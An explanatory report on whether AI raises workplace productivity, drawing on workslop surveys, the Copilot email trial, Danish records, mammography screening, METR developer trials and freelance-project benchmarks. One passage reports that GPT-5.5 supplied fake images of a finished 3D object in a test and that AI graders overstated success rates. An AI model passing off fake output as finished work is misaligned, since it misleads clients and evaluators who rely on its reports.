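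Some employees who saved effort by using AI then worked to hide it. One person who had moved from manual labour into office work removed filler from AI reports, changed unfamiliar words, and sometimes added a grammatical error so that colleagues would think a human had written them. Cutting the filler helps readers, but adding the error is busywork. Other employees kept the saved time for themselves. A software developer finished one task in 16 minutes, did not tell the employer, and took the rest of the day off, so the firm got the same output for the same pay.

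Relying on AI for meeting notes can also make shared records less accurate. A project lead said that colleagues participated less in meetings, or skipped them, because they expected AI to provide notes. The notes sometimes left out tasks that people had agreed to do and listed others that nobody had assigned. Low attendance also leaves fewer people who can correct these errors.

The interviews show how workslop can escape notice, but not how common it is. In many cases, interviewees described an activity that might hide effort but did not say that it did. Participants described their own behaviour to a chatbot, and nobody observed them at work or asked their colleagues.

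### Why checking takes so long

In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, explains why recipients find checking AI output tiring. People usually know when something they are writing is good enough, but a checker doesn't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like, and so has no obvious point at which to stop. Checkers who find an error must correct it and check again.

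Checkers also get worse at finding errors as errors become rarer. Feigh compares them to airport security staff, who miss unusual threats more often than common ones. Suppose a report takes 20 minutes to check. If one report in five contains an error, a perfect checker finds one every 100 minutes on average. If AI improves and only one report in 50 contains an error, the checker finds one every 1,000 minutes. The firm is better off with fewer errors, but the checker spends just as long on each report and nearly always finds nothing. Feigh says people in this position can gradually become less vigilant.

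AI text is also hard to check because its tone is equally confident whether the work is good or bad, and people tend to believe material that is easy to read. A review of 86 studies found that people remember what they have written better than what they have only read, so an author who uses AI loses some of the knowledge that would have helped with checking. In another study Feigh cites, AI's reasoning helped people catch mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones.

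The length of a document is a poor guide to how long it will take to check. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), which is about scientific research, lists factors that matter more: how new the claim is, what evidence exists, how much the checker knows and how serious a mistake would be. Checking a one-line calculation may require a new experiment, while an expert could approve ten pages of familiar material quickly. Better models can help with checking, but they can also produce more material to check and lead people to work on subjects they know less well.

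Psychologists and engineers saw similar problems in earlier automation. *Ironies of Generative AI*, by Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, draws on more than three decades of research in fields such as aviation and automated driving to give four reasons why AI can reduce productivity. AI shifts people from producing work to evaluating it, rearranges their work in unhelpful ways, interrupts them, and tends to make easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder. An accountant, for example, might save time on routine letters but then face an unfamiliar tax calculation with no steps shown.

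Good measurements of checking time are scarce. Feigh cites a randomised trial in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. The trial timed whole tasks, so it does not show how much of the delay came from checking. The developers' misjudgment is a reason to distrust surveys in which people estimate their own time. *Do Employees Double-Check AI?* (Chang-Chien, Shen and Perdana, 2026) proposes a more direct test. Participants will review literature with AI material that may include fabricated citations, while a computer records whether they verify it. The experiment will vary the time pressure and participants' ability to check.

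Software companies' surveys give larger numbers, but they are weak evidence because the companies sell products to the firms whose problems they describe. Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, reports in *The Workslop Crisis* that people lose about four of every ten hours they gain from AI to correcting and clarifying its output, which would still leave them six. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* cites a figure from the accounting-software company Sage of perhaps 15 hours or more a week spent verifying information and correcting errors. This is many times the 3.4 hours a month in the workslop preprint, partly because Sage's figure covers people checking for themselves and the preprint covers work from colleagues.

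*AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) describes a global survey in which 66% of employees who used AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it. The figure does not show how often they did so or whether the output was wrong. A survey of time spent on checking would count a skipped check as time saved, but skipping it can be expensive. The consulting firm Deloitte Australia apologised after readers found several AI-generated errors in a A$440,000 report for the Australian government.

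### How firms are responding

Some employers who are enthusiastic about AI have begun to complain about low-value output. Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the online-shopping software company Shopify, said in September 2026 that employees were throwing "slop grenades" at each other (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Shopify CEO says employees' 'slop grenades' are making more work*). He meant AI output that people pass on without taking responsibility for whether it is useful or correct. His example was a needlessly long AI-written email whose recipient needs another AI tool to summarise it, which is almost exactly the situation in Fishburne's cartoon.

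Lütke gave an impression rather than a measurement, but it is notable because Shopify had gone "all-in" on AI (International Business Times UK, *Shopify Went All-In on AI*, 2026) and had little reason to exaggerate the drawbacks. Some firms are also paying outsiders to repair AI output. Southern's *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers* (2026) points to rising demand for this work on freelance marketplaces. Payment for repairs is firmer evidence of a cost than an employee's recollection, although the client may still have spent less than it would have without AI.

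The simplest rule is that senders must read and check AI output before passing it on. In the Microsoft survey, 630 of the 991 classified answers (63.6%) treated this as the minimum. Some respondents wanted more checking when mistakes would do more harm, and did not accept a second pass by AI as a review. Fourteen objected to colleagues who attached a note asking the recipient to verify the content, because this left the recipient to do the checking that the sender had skipped.

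Respondents disagreed more about whether senders should have to declare that they used AI. They wanted a declaration in 118 answers, but in 50 they rejected the idea or thought the real lapse was failing to use AI. Van Nuenen and colleagues doubt that a general disclosure rule would achieve much, because it would not reveal how much thought went into the work. They suggest that employers specify which parts a person must do. For example, a firm might require a named employee to open every source a report cites.

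Choudhuri and colleagues propose attaching a short summary to each piece of work that records who is accountable, what AI contributed, what somebody has checked and which questions remain. This could save the recipient from repeating a check, but only if the sender fills it in honestly. If AI writes the summary and nobody reads it, the firm has one more unnecessary document. *AI Debt* recommends automatic tests of citations, compulsory reviews at set stages and rights for the people who receive the work. Automatic tests look especially useful because they reduce the time spent checking instead of moving it to somebody else.

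The workslop researchers advise managers to explain where AI is appropriate instead of urging staff to use it everywhere. Hancock told Fortune that teams with high standards, whose members criticise each other's work and accept criticism, experience less workslop. This may be because criticism discourages workslop, or because careful people both welcome criticism and send better work.

Any rule that requires human review needs enough capable reviewers. Tate and Yang (2026), in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, warn that if overloaded experts resign, firms may replace them with junior staff who trust AI more and approve its output faster. Review would then be quicker but less reliable. They recommend that firms budget for review as separate work, which would also record its cost.

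## Does AI shorten the working day or fill it?

Some AI output needs little checking and lets people finish tasks sooner, but few of them seem to go home earlier. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked Danish workers how they used the time chatbots saved them. Among users, 85% had spent it on other tasks at work, and fewer than 10% had taken more breaks or leisure. It is harder to tell whether working days have become longer, because researchers who watched people use AI did not publish how many hours those people worked, and official records probably miss brief AI use outside normal hours.

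### A company where people took on more

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of UC Berkeley's Haas School of Business, spent eight months of 2025 studying a US technology company with about 200 employees. They described their early results in *AI Doesn't Reduce Work*, a February 2026 article in *Harvard Business Review*. The company paid for AI tools but did not require anyone to use them. The researchers observed the office two days a week, followed internal messages and held more than 40 interviews with staff in engineering, product, design, research and operations. Ye said in an interview for the school that they had not started with a theory about whether AI reduces work.

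They found that jobs broadened. Product managers and designers began writing code, researchers took on engineering tasks, and people attempted work they would once have put off or sent to an outsider. The company might otherwise have hired somebody to do some of this work. But engineers then spent more time reviewing and correcting their colleagues' AI-assisted code, coaching them and finishing changes they had left half done. Engineers gave much of this help in chat messages or at somebody's desk, so it would be easy to leave out of an estimate of how long the code took.

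Work also spread into breaks. Employees could start a task by typing one line, so they sent prompts at lunch, in meetings and just before leaving their desks to keep the AI working while they were away. Prompting felt more like chatting than working, and some people realised only later that they no longer felt rested after breaks.

The third change was that people kept more work going at once. A programmer might write code by hand while AI produced another version, run several AI agents side by side, or revive an old project because AI could handle it in the background. Employees liked the sense of momentum, but they had to keep switching their attention and checking the AI's work.

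Ranganathan and Ye think these habits reinforce each other. When people see colleagues working faster, they come to expect that speed, so they rely on AI more and attempt more. One engineer had hoped to work less but concluded, "You just work the same amount or even more." Ye was struck that people talked about momentum and new abilities while prompting, but sometimes felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off when they looked back over a longer period.

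The study covers one small firm in an industry that adopts AI easily. It had no comparison group, so a deadline, a growing business or a new manager could explain some of the extra work. Ranganathan and Ye also did not measure the value of what employees produced. A designer's hour of prompting over lunch was worthwhile if the resulting prototype saves an engineer a week of guessing what the designer wants, but probably not if the engineer has to rewrite the code from scratch.

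The researchers advise companies to agree on when AI-assisted work should stop or wait. A firm could hold back non-urgent updates, or require someone to offer a counterargument before a major decision. The researchers did not test these suggestions.

### Fewer hours on email

A randomised experiment gives more reliable numbers, but for a narrower part of the working week. Between September 2023 and October 2024, Microsoft and 66 large firms recruited 7,137 workers and gave half of them, chosen by lottery, access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds AI to the programs they already used for email, documents and meetings. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) followed both groups for six months through the programs' activity records, so the results do not depend on anyone's memory. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft, though they had full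 discretion over what they reported.

Workers given access to Copilot spent an average of 1.3 fewer hours a week on email. This is the effect of offering the tool (the intention-to-treat estimate), so it includes many workers who seldom used it. The average worker with access used Copilot in only 41% of the weeks. Some workers became regular users, using it in at least half of the weeks, because they were given access. For them, the estimated saving was 3.6 hours a week, or 31% of the 11.7 hours the average worker had previously spent on email.

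The researchers calculated the larger figure by assuming that the average saving across the whole group came entirely from the additional regular users created by the lottery. Comparing regular users with everyone else could have been misleading, because regular users may have had more email to begin with or more patience with new software. The average saving was 1.29 hours and the larger figure is 3.56 hours per additional regular user, which implies that access raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points.

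A firm that buys the tool for all its staff should therefore expect to save closer to 1.3 hours per person, unless it can persuade more of them to use it. The 3.6-hour figure for regular users is also too high if occasional use saved any time.

Regular users replied to about as many conversations as before, even though email had become quicker, so the elasticity that can cancel out a time saving was close to zero. Nearly a quarter of the time they saved, about 50 minutes a week, came from email outside normal working hours. For this task at least, AI reduced evening work, whereas it moved some work into the evening at the company the Berkeley researchers studied.

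Regular users also gained almost four hours a week of "concentration time", which Dillon and colleagues define as blocks of at least 30 minutes in the working day without any activity in the email program. The records would look the same whether people spent these blocks on difficult work, on small jobs in another program or talking to a colleague. Time spent in Word and the number of documents completed did not change significantly.

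Workers also finished documents somewhat faster, but the evidence for this is weaker. Regular users took about 5% less time to complete the average document, a difference that could be due to chance. For documents that several people had edited, they took 25% less time, about nine calendar days instead of twelve. These times include nights and waiting, so they don't measure hours of work.

Time in meetings did not change, although people used Copilot most in meetings. Dillon and colleagues suggest that one person can change how they deal with email, but needs colleagues to agree before a meeting can be shorter. The typical worker with access had only one close colleague who also had it. Because most of the people writing to these workers lacked Copilot, the experiment also cannot show what happens to email once everyone has AI. If those people could also produce messages with almost no effort,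 the inbox might fill up again.

### Danish records of hours and pay

If people were turning saved time into shorter days or higher pay, official records should eventually show it. Humlum and Vestergaard linked survey answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces to monthly records of their earnings and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations, including accounting, teaching, clerical work and software development, in which chatbots can help with many tasks. The researchers compared how earnings and hours had changed for chatbot users and for similar non-users since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

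By December 2024 they found no difference on either measure. The latest version of the study, dated March 2026, rules out average effects larger than 2%, which is about 45 minutes in Denmark's standard 37-hour week. An earlier version, summarised by FlowingData (2025), put the limit at 1%. The study could therefore have missed a small average change in weekly hours, but not a gain or loss of half a day.

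Chatbot users earned about 9% more than non-users if their employers encouraged AI, and 4% more otherwise. The gap was already there before ChatGPT, so looking only at pay in 2024, without the comparison over time, would have wrongly suggested that AI caused it.

In workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots, supplied one and provided training, 28% of workers used chatbots every day and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. Earnings had not changed, even among people who reported savings that large. Humlum and Vestergaard consider several explanations. Workers may overestimate the savings, or they may value the easier work enough to accept the same pay for it. Firms may also be in the dip of a productivity J-curve, with staff spending the saved time on changes that have not yet produced benefits.

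Some of the time went into work that AI had created. Where employers had done nothing to promote chatbots, 8% of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of them. In workplaces with an AI programme, the share was about 17%. About 42% of the new tasks involved producing content, such as drafting marketing copy, 26% involved fitting AI into the workplace, and 35% involved reviewing AI output or making sure that its use followed ethical and legal rules.

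Chatbots can also create work for people who don't use them. Among teachers who did not use one, 10% reported new work, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of AI. These teachers had no time savings from chatbots to offset the extra work. Checking for AI-written homework is necessary if teachers are still to learn from homework what a student knows, but they used to learn this without the extra checking.

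The Danish results are compatible with what Ranganathan and Ye saw. People can fit more tasks into the same hours, and the official figures may not include unpaid work in the evening or at lunch. The records also stop at the end of 2024, while some employees in the Berkeley study were running several AI agents at once in 2025. The Danish study mainly shows that reported time savings can be large while recorded hours stay the same.

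### More ideas than laboratories can test

In science, the time AI saves can move work to a later step. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average and putting most of that time back into research. According to DeepTech's Chinese-language article on the survey, *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), nearly 30% of the saved time went into producing more research, about 20% into experiments and collecting data, and a similar share into harder problems. Out of seven hours, that would be about two hours on more output and an hour and a half on each of the others.

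AI can suggest a protein in minutes, but somebody still has to make it and test it in a living system. In the survey, 41% of scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. Mathematicians and computer scientists have less of this problem because they can often test an idea entirely on a computer.

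A longer list of ideas can be useful even if the number of experiments stays the same. Suppose a laboratory can run ten experiments a year, and AI lengthens its list from 12 ideas to 100. The laboratory still runs ten experiments, but it can now choose them from 100 ideas. Its results should improve if the scientists can tell which ideas are best. If they can't, they have 88 more ideas to read and no better results.

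Mihai Codreanu, one of the survey's leaders, told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that it did not assess the quality of the waiting hypotheses. He suspects that many are worth considering, and thinks AI could help to rank them by feasibility, novelty and value. Scientists may not be choosing the most valuable ones. About half of those surveyed said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, although a majority also said that it had made research more ambitious.

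Not all seven hours are free for new research, either. Of the scientists who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking AI output, or more than an hour and three-quarters if they saved seven hours. These figures are self-reported estimates from scientists recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

*We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes a much smaller project that shows how unread output can build up within days or hours. Three teams worked on research problems under time pressure with AI assistants. All three complained that AI produced material faster than they could take it in, and two cut back on AI or switched it off at important moments. The teams logged 33 exchanges with AI, but they recorded accepting the result of only one and recorded no decision for 27. People in a hurry may not have filled in the log, and a team with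 several weeks might have caught up with its reading.

### Hours saved on work nobody would have done

Estimating how much time AI saves someone is harder than it seems. The research group METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked how much more value they were creating with AI, as distinct from how much faster they were working. The two can differ when AI changes which tasks people choose to do. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data.

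Suppose the dashboard would take 20 hours to build by hand and takes one hour with AI. As with the padded memo, the researcher can truthfully report saving 19 hours even if nobody would have built the dashboard by hand. In that case, the researcher either works an extra hour that week or spends an hour less on another task.

This may help explain why people report such large savings without working less. In *The Work AI Index 2026*, by Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, workers said AI saved them 11 hours a week, more than a quarter of a 40-hour job. The survey comes from Glean, a company that sells AI software to businesses, although several academics, including Ranganathan, worked on it. The Miami Herald, which interviewed one of these academics, Paul Leonardi, reports that most employees spend over six hours a week on tasks such as correcting their chatbots' output and finding the documents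 the AI needs. If workers had not already subtracted that time from the 11 hours, the net saving would be less than five hours.

Activity logs don't rely on people's memory, but many record what people ask AI to do and not how long they work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study for OpenAI, examined more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists had sent to ChatGPT. After about a third of their requests, the scientists followed up on the output, for example by asking the AI to clarify, check or revise it. The logs cannot show how long the scientists then spent checking the answers in the library or the laboratory. The 15 million exchanges with Google's Gemini that Codreanu and colleagues analysed alongside their survey have the same limitation.

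Microsoft's records from its office programs cover more of the day, but they still leave out corridor conversations and time spent thinking. All three companies also sell the tools they are studying, so it would help to have similar measurements from employers or universities.

### When a longer day is worth it

Like Harford's freelance programmer, people may work longer hours with AI because they get more done per hour, so longer hours would not prove that AI creates busywork. Suppose a consultant used to complete ten useful analyses in a 40-hour week and now works 45 hours with AI. If the consultant completes 15 analyses, output per hour has risen by a third. If the consultant completes only 11, output per hour has fallen by about 2%. The consultant might feel equally busy and productive in both cases.

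Higher pay does not explain longer hours for everyone. The average chatbot user in Denmark earned no more per hour than before, so any who worked unpaid evenings were not doing it for an immediate raise. They might have hoped for promotion, feared falling behind their colleagues or enjoyed the work. Ranganathan and Ye found both enjoyment and rising expectations at the company they studied, and they warn that the early rise in output may fade as people tire and make more mistakes. Their study covered one firm for eight months, which is too little to show how often that happens.

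Shorter hours are just as ambiguous. When the software developer finished a task in 16 minutes and took the rest of the day off, output per hour worked rose, but the employer would see no change if it recorded a full day.

Unrecorded work causes the opposite error. If the consultant's firm counts only the 40 contracted hours, 11 analyses look like a 10% improvement on the original ten, even though output per hour has fallen. The employees Ranganathan and Ye studied did their extra prompting at times a timesheet is likely to miss, such as lunch breaks and early mornings. A firm could therefore report higher productivity because its staff worked extra hours that it didn't record.

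## Where has AI raised production that others value?

Hours and time savings are easy to misjudge, so the best evidence that AI is useful comes from people who did not use it, such as doctors who later find a tumour that screening missed, customers whose problem has gone away, or clients deciding whether to accept a finished job. By this standard, AI has raised useful production in some tasks, and it can now complete many freelance projects from start to finish. Gains in firms' finished output are smaller and less certain, and national figures do not yet show how much AI has contributed.

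### Breast screening with fewer readings

One of the clearest gains comes from breast screening, where the AI generates no text. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard method or to screening with AI. The women joined between April 2021 and December 2022.

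The software was a neural network that analyzes images. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software sent low-risk and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer, so the AI did not cause more false alarms. These results don't depend on anyone's opinion of the software, because missed cancers show up later.

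The radiologists also had 44% less to read, according to earlier results of the same trial reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. That is a drop from two readings per mammogram to about 1.1. Lund University, whose researchers worked on the trial, points out that breast radiologists are in short supply, so the time saved is likely to be useful.

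The benefit to patients is less certain. ecancer, a cancer news site, reported that AI-supported screening reduced later diagnoses by 12%. The rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, but the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues conclude only that AI was not appreciably worse. They had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%.

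The published percentages imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which showed a smaller gap of 6.1 to 5.1 that could have been due to chance. In the full results, AI screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer appeared in the next two years. Without AI, the other 1.2 would presumably have been found after that or never. Early detection can save a life, but it leads to needless treatment when the cancer is harmless. Encouragingly, the improvement was in detecting invasive cancers, but longer follow-up is needed to know how many women benefited.

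AI reduced the amount of reading only because the screening procedure changed. In another study, clinics kept both radiologists and added AI as a third reader. This also worked better than conventional screening, but two people still had to read each mammogram.

### Customer support and set programming tasks

The best-documented workplace gain from generative AI is in customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 support agents whose firm gave them an assistant based on GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. The assistant suggested replies during text chats with customers, and agents could use, edit or ignore them. The firm introduced it in stages in 2020 and 2021, so the economists could compare agents who had it with those who did not yet.

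Customer service agents with an AI assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. Newer and less skilled agents gained the most, while the most experienced became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers. Customers were also less likely to ask for a manager.

When programmers all do the same task, researchers can judge their work by the same standard. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes an experiment of this kind, run in May and June 2022, just before GitHub Copilot went on general sale. The researchers recruited 95 professional programmers through the freelance marketplace Upwork and gave a randomly chosen group access to Copilot and a one-minute video about it. Everyone had to write a simple web server that passed a series of automatic tests. The Copilot group was 56% faster.

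The task was small, the tests were visible, and the AI had probably seen many similar programs in training. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a more realistic task. Three AI features, in their summer 2024 versions, reduced the time engineers took by about 21%, though the estimate is imprecise.

Other researchers have studied programmers in their ordinary jobs and found that they submit 14% to 51% more code or changes with AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, argue that these numbers can rise without any gain in production. AI may write longer code that does the same thing, or a developer may split one change into three.

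### METR's trials with experienced developers

Becker and colleagues at METR designed a trial to avoid this problem. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and the researchers then decided at random whether AI was allowed on each one. The researchers measured how long each predefined task took to finish, so writing more code could not improve the result.

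Another developer usually reviewed the work before the project accepted it, and the measured time included any corrections the reviewer asked for. The developers reported their own hours, but most also recorded their screens. When allowed to use AI, they mainly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best tools available between February and June 2025.

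In the trial that Feigh cites, developers took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. Beforehand, they had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of almost 40%.

The developers knew their projects extremely well, so AI could add little to their knowledge. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. The trial therefore does not show that AI slowed down programmers in general, even in early 2025.

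METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time, AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for the original group and 4% for the new group. Both estimates are compatible with anything from a substantial time saving to a 9% slowdown.

METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though METR had also cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it.

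An invented example shows how much this could matter. A developer has eight two-hour tasks that AI shortens by 5%, and two twenty-hour tasks that it shortens to two hours each. All ten tasks would take 56 hours by hand and just over 19 with AI, a saving of 66%. If the developer submits only the eight short tasks, the experiment finds a saving of 5%. However, if nobody would have bothered with the long tasks by hand, 66% overstates the gain, as the time saved did for the METR researcher's dashboard.

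METR has also collected evidence that depends more on users and the tasks they choose. In January 2026, an exploratory METR analysis of seven employees' sessions with a coding agent estimated that the work would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI. The analysis treats these figures as an upper limit on the productivity gain. In METR's survey of technical workers, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It was able to check the published work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change.

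Most relevant experiments other than METR's tested tools from 2024 or earlier. Firms have since replaced these tools with agents that can search a large project, run programs and correct their own mistakes. A pilot experiment in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives an idea of how quickly the tools are improving. Researchers randomly assigned participants to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

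The pilot measured the program's running time, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's impression. Everyone used AI, so the pilot cannot show the total gain from using it. It does suggest that an experiment's results can be out of date within months. The 2025 slowdown is therefore weak evidence about the tools programmers use now, although the gap between what the developers believed and what happened may well persist.

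### Whole freelance projects

AI may speed up one step of a job without being able to finish the whole job. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can complete entire projects that people would normally be paid to do. Its 240 projects came mostly from experienced freelancers on Upwork and include architecture, animation, product design, audio production and data analysis. The freelancers took a median of 11.5 hours per project, and the median cost was $200. The averages were 28.9 hours and $633.

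The AI receives the written brief and any accompanying files. Three people separately compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The automation rate is the share of projects in which a majority judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the freelancer's. In the first round of tests, evaluators agreed 94% of the time.

In October 2025 the best system, an AI agent called Manus, succeeded on only 2.5% of projects. These were mostly cheap and accounted for 1.2% of the total value. Across all the systems, evaluators judged nearly half of the work poor in quality and more than a third incomplete. Some files would not open, and some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

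新智元, a Chinese technology outlet, reported that Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) put Fable 5.2 at 41.3% in November. The best result had therefore risen about 16-fold in just over a year. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

The rise came partly from better models and partly from the test setup. In the July tests, a second AI agent played a demanding client, opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back for correction. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. A firm that only types the brief into a chatbot should expect a lower success rate.

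The results of the July tests also depended on who judged the work. When the organisers tried replacing the human evaluators with AI, the AI evaluators overestimated one model's success rate almost threefold and another's about two and a half times. In one 3D-modelling project, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 supplied fake images of the finished object, which an evaluator could discover only by opening the 3D model itself.

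If AI succeeds on 41.3% of projects, it may save a client a lot of time, even after checking. Suppose a client gives AI 100 projects of average length, which would take freelancers 2,890 hours. If the successful projects are as long as the rest on average, AI replaces about 1,190 hours of work. The original evaluators each took an average of 11.4 minutes to judge a project, so three of them would need a total of 57 hours to judge all 100.

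However, they had a professional's finished version beside them, which a real client would not have. Without it, checking a building design or a set of accounts could take much longer. The client must also pay for failed attempts. At July's success rate and the full $150 per attempt, each acceptable result would cost about $930, more than the average freelancer charged. A success rate of 41.3% would reduce that to about $360, less than the average project cost but more than the median.

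The index leaves out work that involves talking to the client or being part of a team, both of which are common in offices. The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that AI failed every task in an earlier, smaller attempt that February. By October, the best models averaged 65% when the researchers graded the output by the standards they expect of people.

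In a later test, neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard Epoch sets for its employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). This is compatible with the freelance results, because an employee has to find out what colleagues need and where the relevant information is, while a freelance brief provides most of this in advance. Work that scores 65% might save a colleague several hours or take just as long to repair, depending on what is wrong with it.

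### More code than finished software

The most detailed evidence on firms comes from software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 companies from January 2021 to March 2026, using records of code, tasks and meetings from Jellyfish, which helps firms track their engineering work. They compared changes at firms that adopted AI early with changes over the same period at firms that adopted it later or not at all.

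Coding assistants, which suggest code as a programmer types, had small effects. Agents increased the number of lines written by 30% and the number of changes submitted for review by 23%. But reviews took longer and produced more comments and requests for revision. Firms completed slightly more tasks and projects, but the increase could have been due to chance.

Chen and Stratton can rule out an increase of more than 12% in completed tasks, but not a gain of 5% or 10%, which would still be valuable to a software firm. They found no sign that firms were completing the same number of tasks but making each one larger. Their measure does not capture whether customers liked the software better.

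Another study, *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the website where many programmers store and share code. It reports that autonomous agents increased saved changes to code by 180%, projects by 50% and software releases by 30%. Of these, releases are closest to what users receive. A 30% increase is large, though a release can be anything from a new product to a minor correction.

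More output per developer may not raise a firm's profit. *Beyond Code Generation* cites a forecast from the research firm Gartner that AI coding could cost more than the average developer's salary by 2028. If a firm spent as much on AI as on a developer's salary, that developer would have to produce twice as much to keep the cost of each piece of software the same.

Larger gains may be possible at firms that use the newest tools heavily. Anthropic reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher there could achieve. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the calculation.

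METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) later examined the company's progress using internal performance data and staff interviews. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. On the simplest reading, the pace would have risen by about a fifth without AI.

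This is unusually good evidence for a single firm, since the team measured improvement in the models and not just the amount of code. But the team's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the choice of tests, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from other companies. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. An AI developer can get more out of AI than most firms can, because its staff know the tools well and can test much of their work automatically.

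### What executives report

Across the wider economy, researchers mostly have to ask executives what AI has done for their firms. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported some effect on operating profit, the same share as before. Companies that already benefited may be benefiting more, which would not change this share. The share also does not measure the size of the gain, because a firm that saved 0.1% of its costs would count the same as one that saved 10%.

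*Firm Data on AI* (2026) reports a larger survey, of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% said AI had affected neither employment nor productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Executives can see sales and costs, so their estimates are better than an employee's guess about the time saved on a memo, but they still have to imagine how the firm would have done without AI.

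Limited use explains part of this. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. The Bureau counts a business as a user whether one person tries a chatbot or the whole firm depends on it.

The most widely quoted figure is more pessimistic than its evidence justifies. *The GenAI Divide* (2025), from MIT's NANDA research project, reported that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

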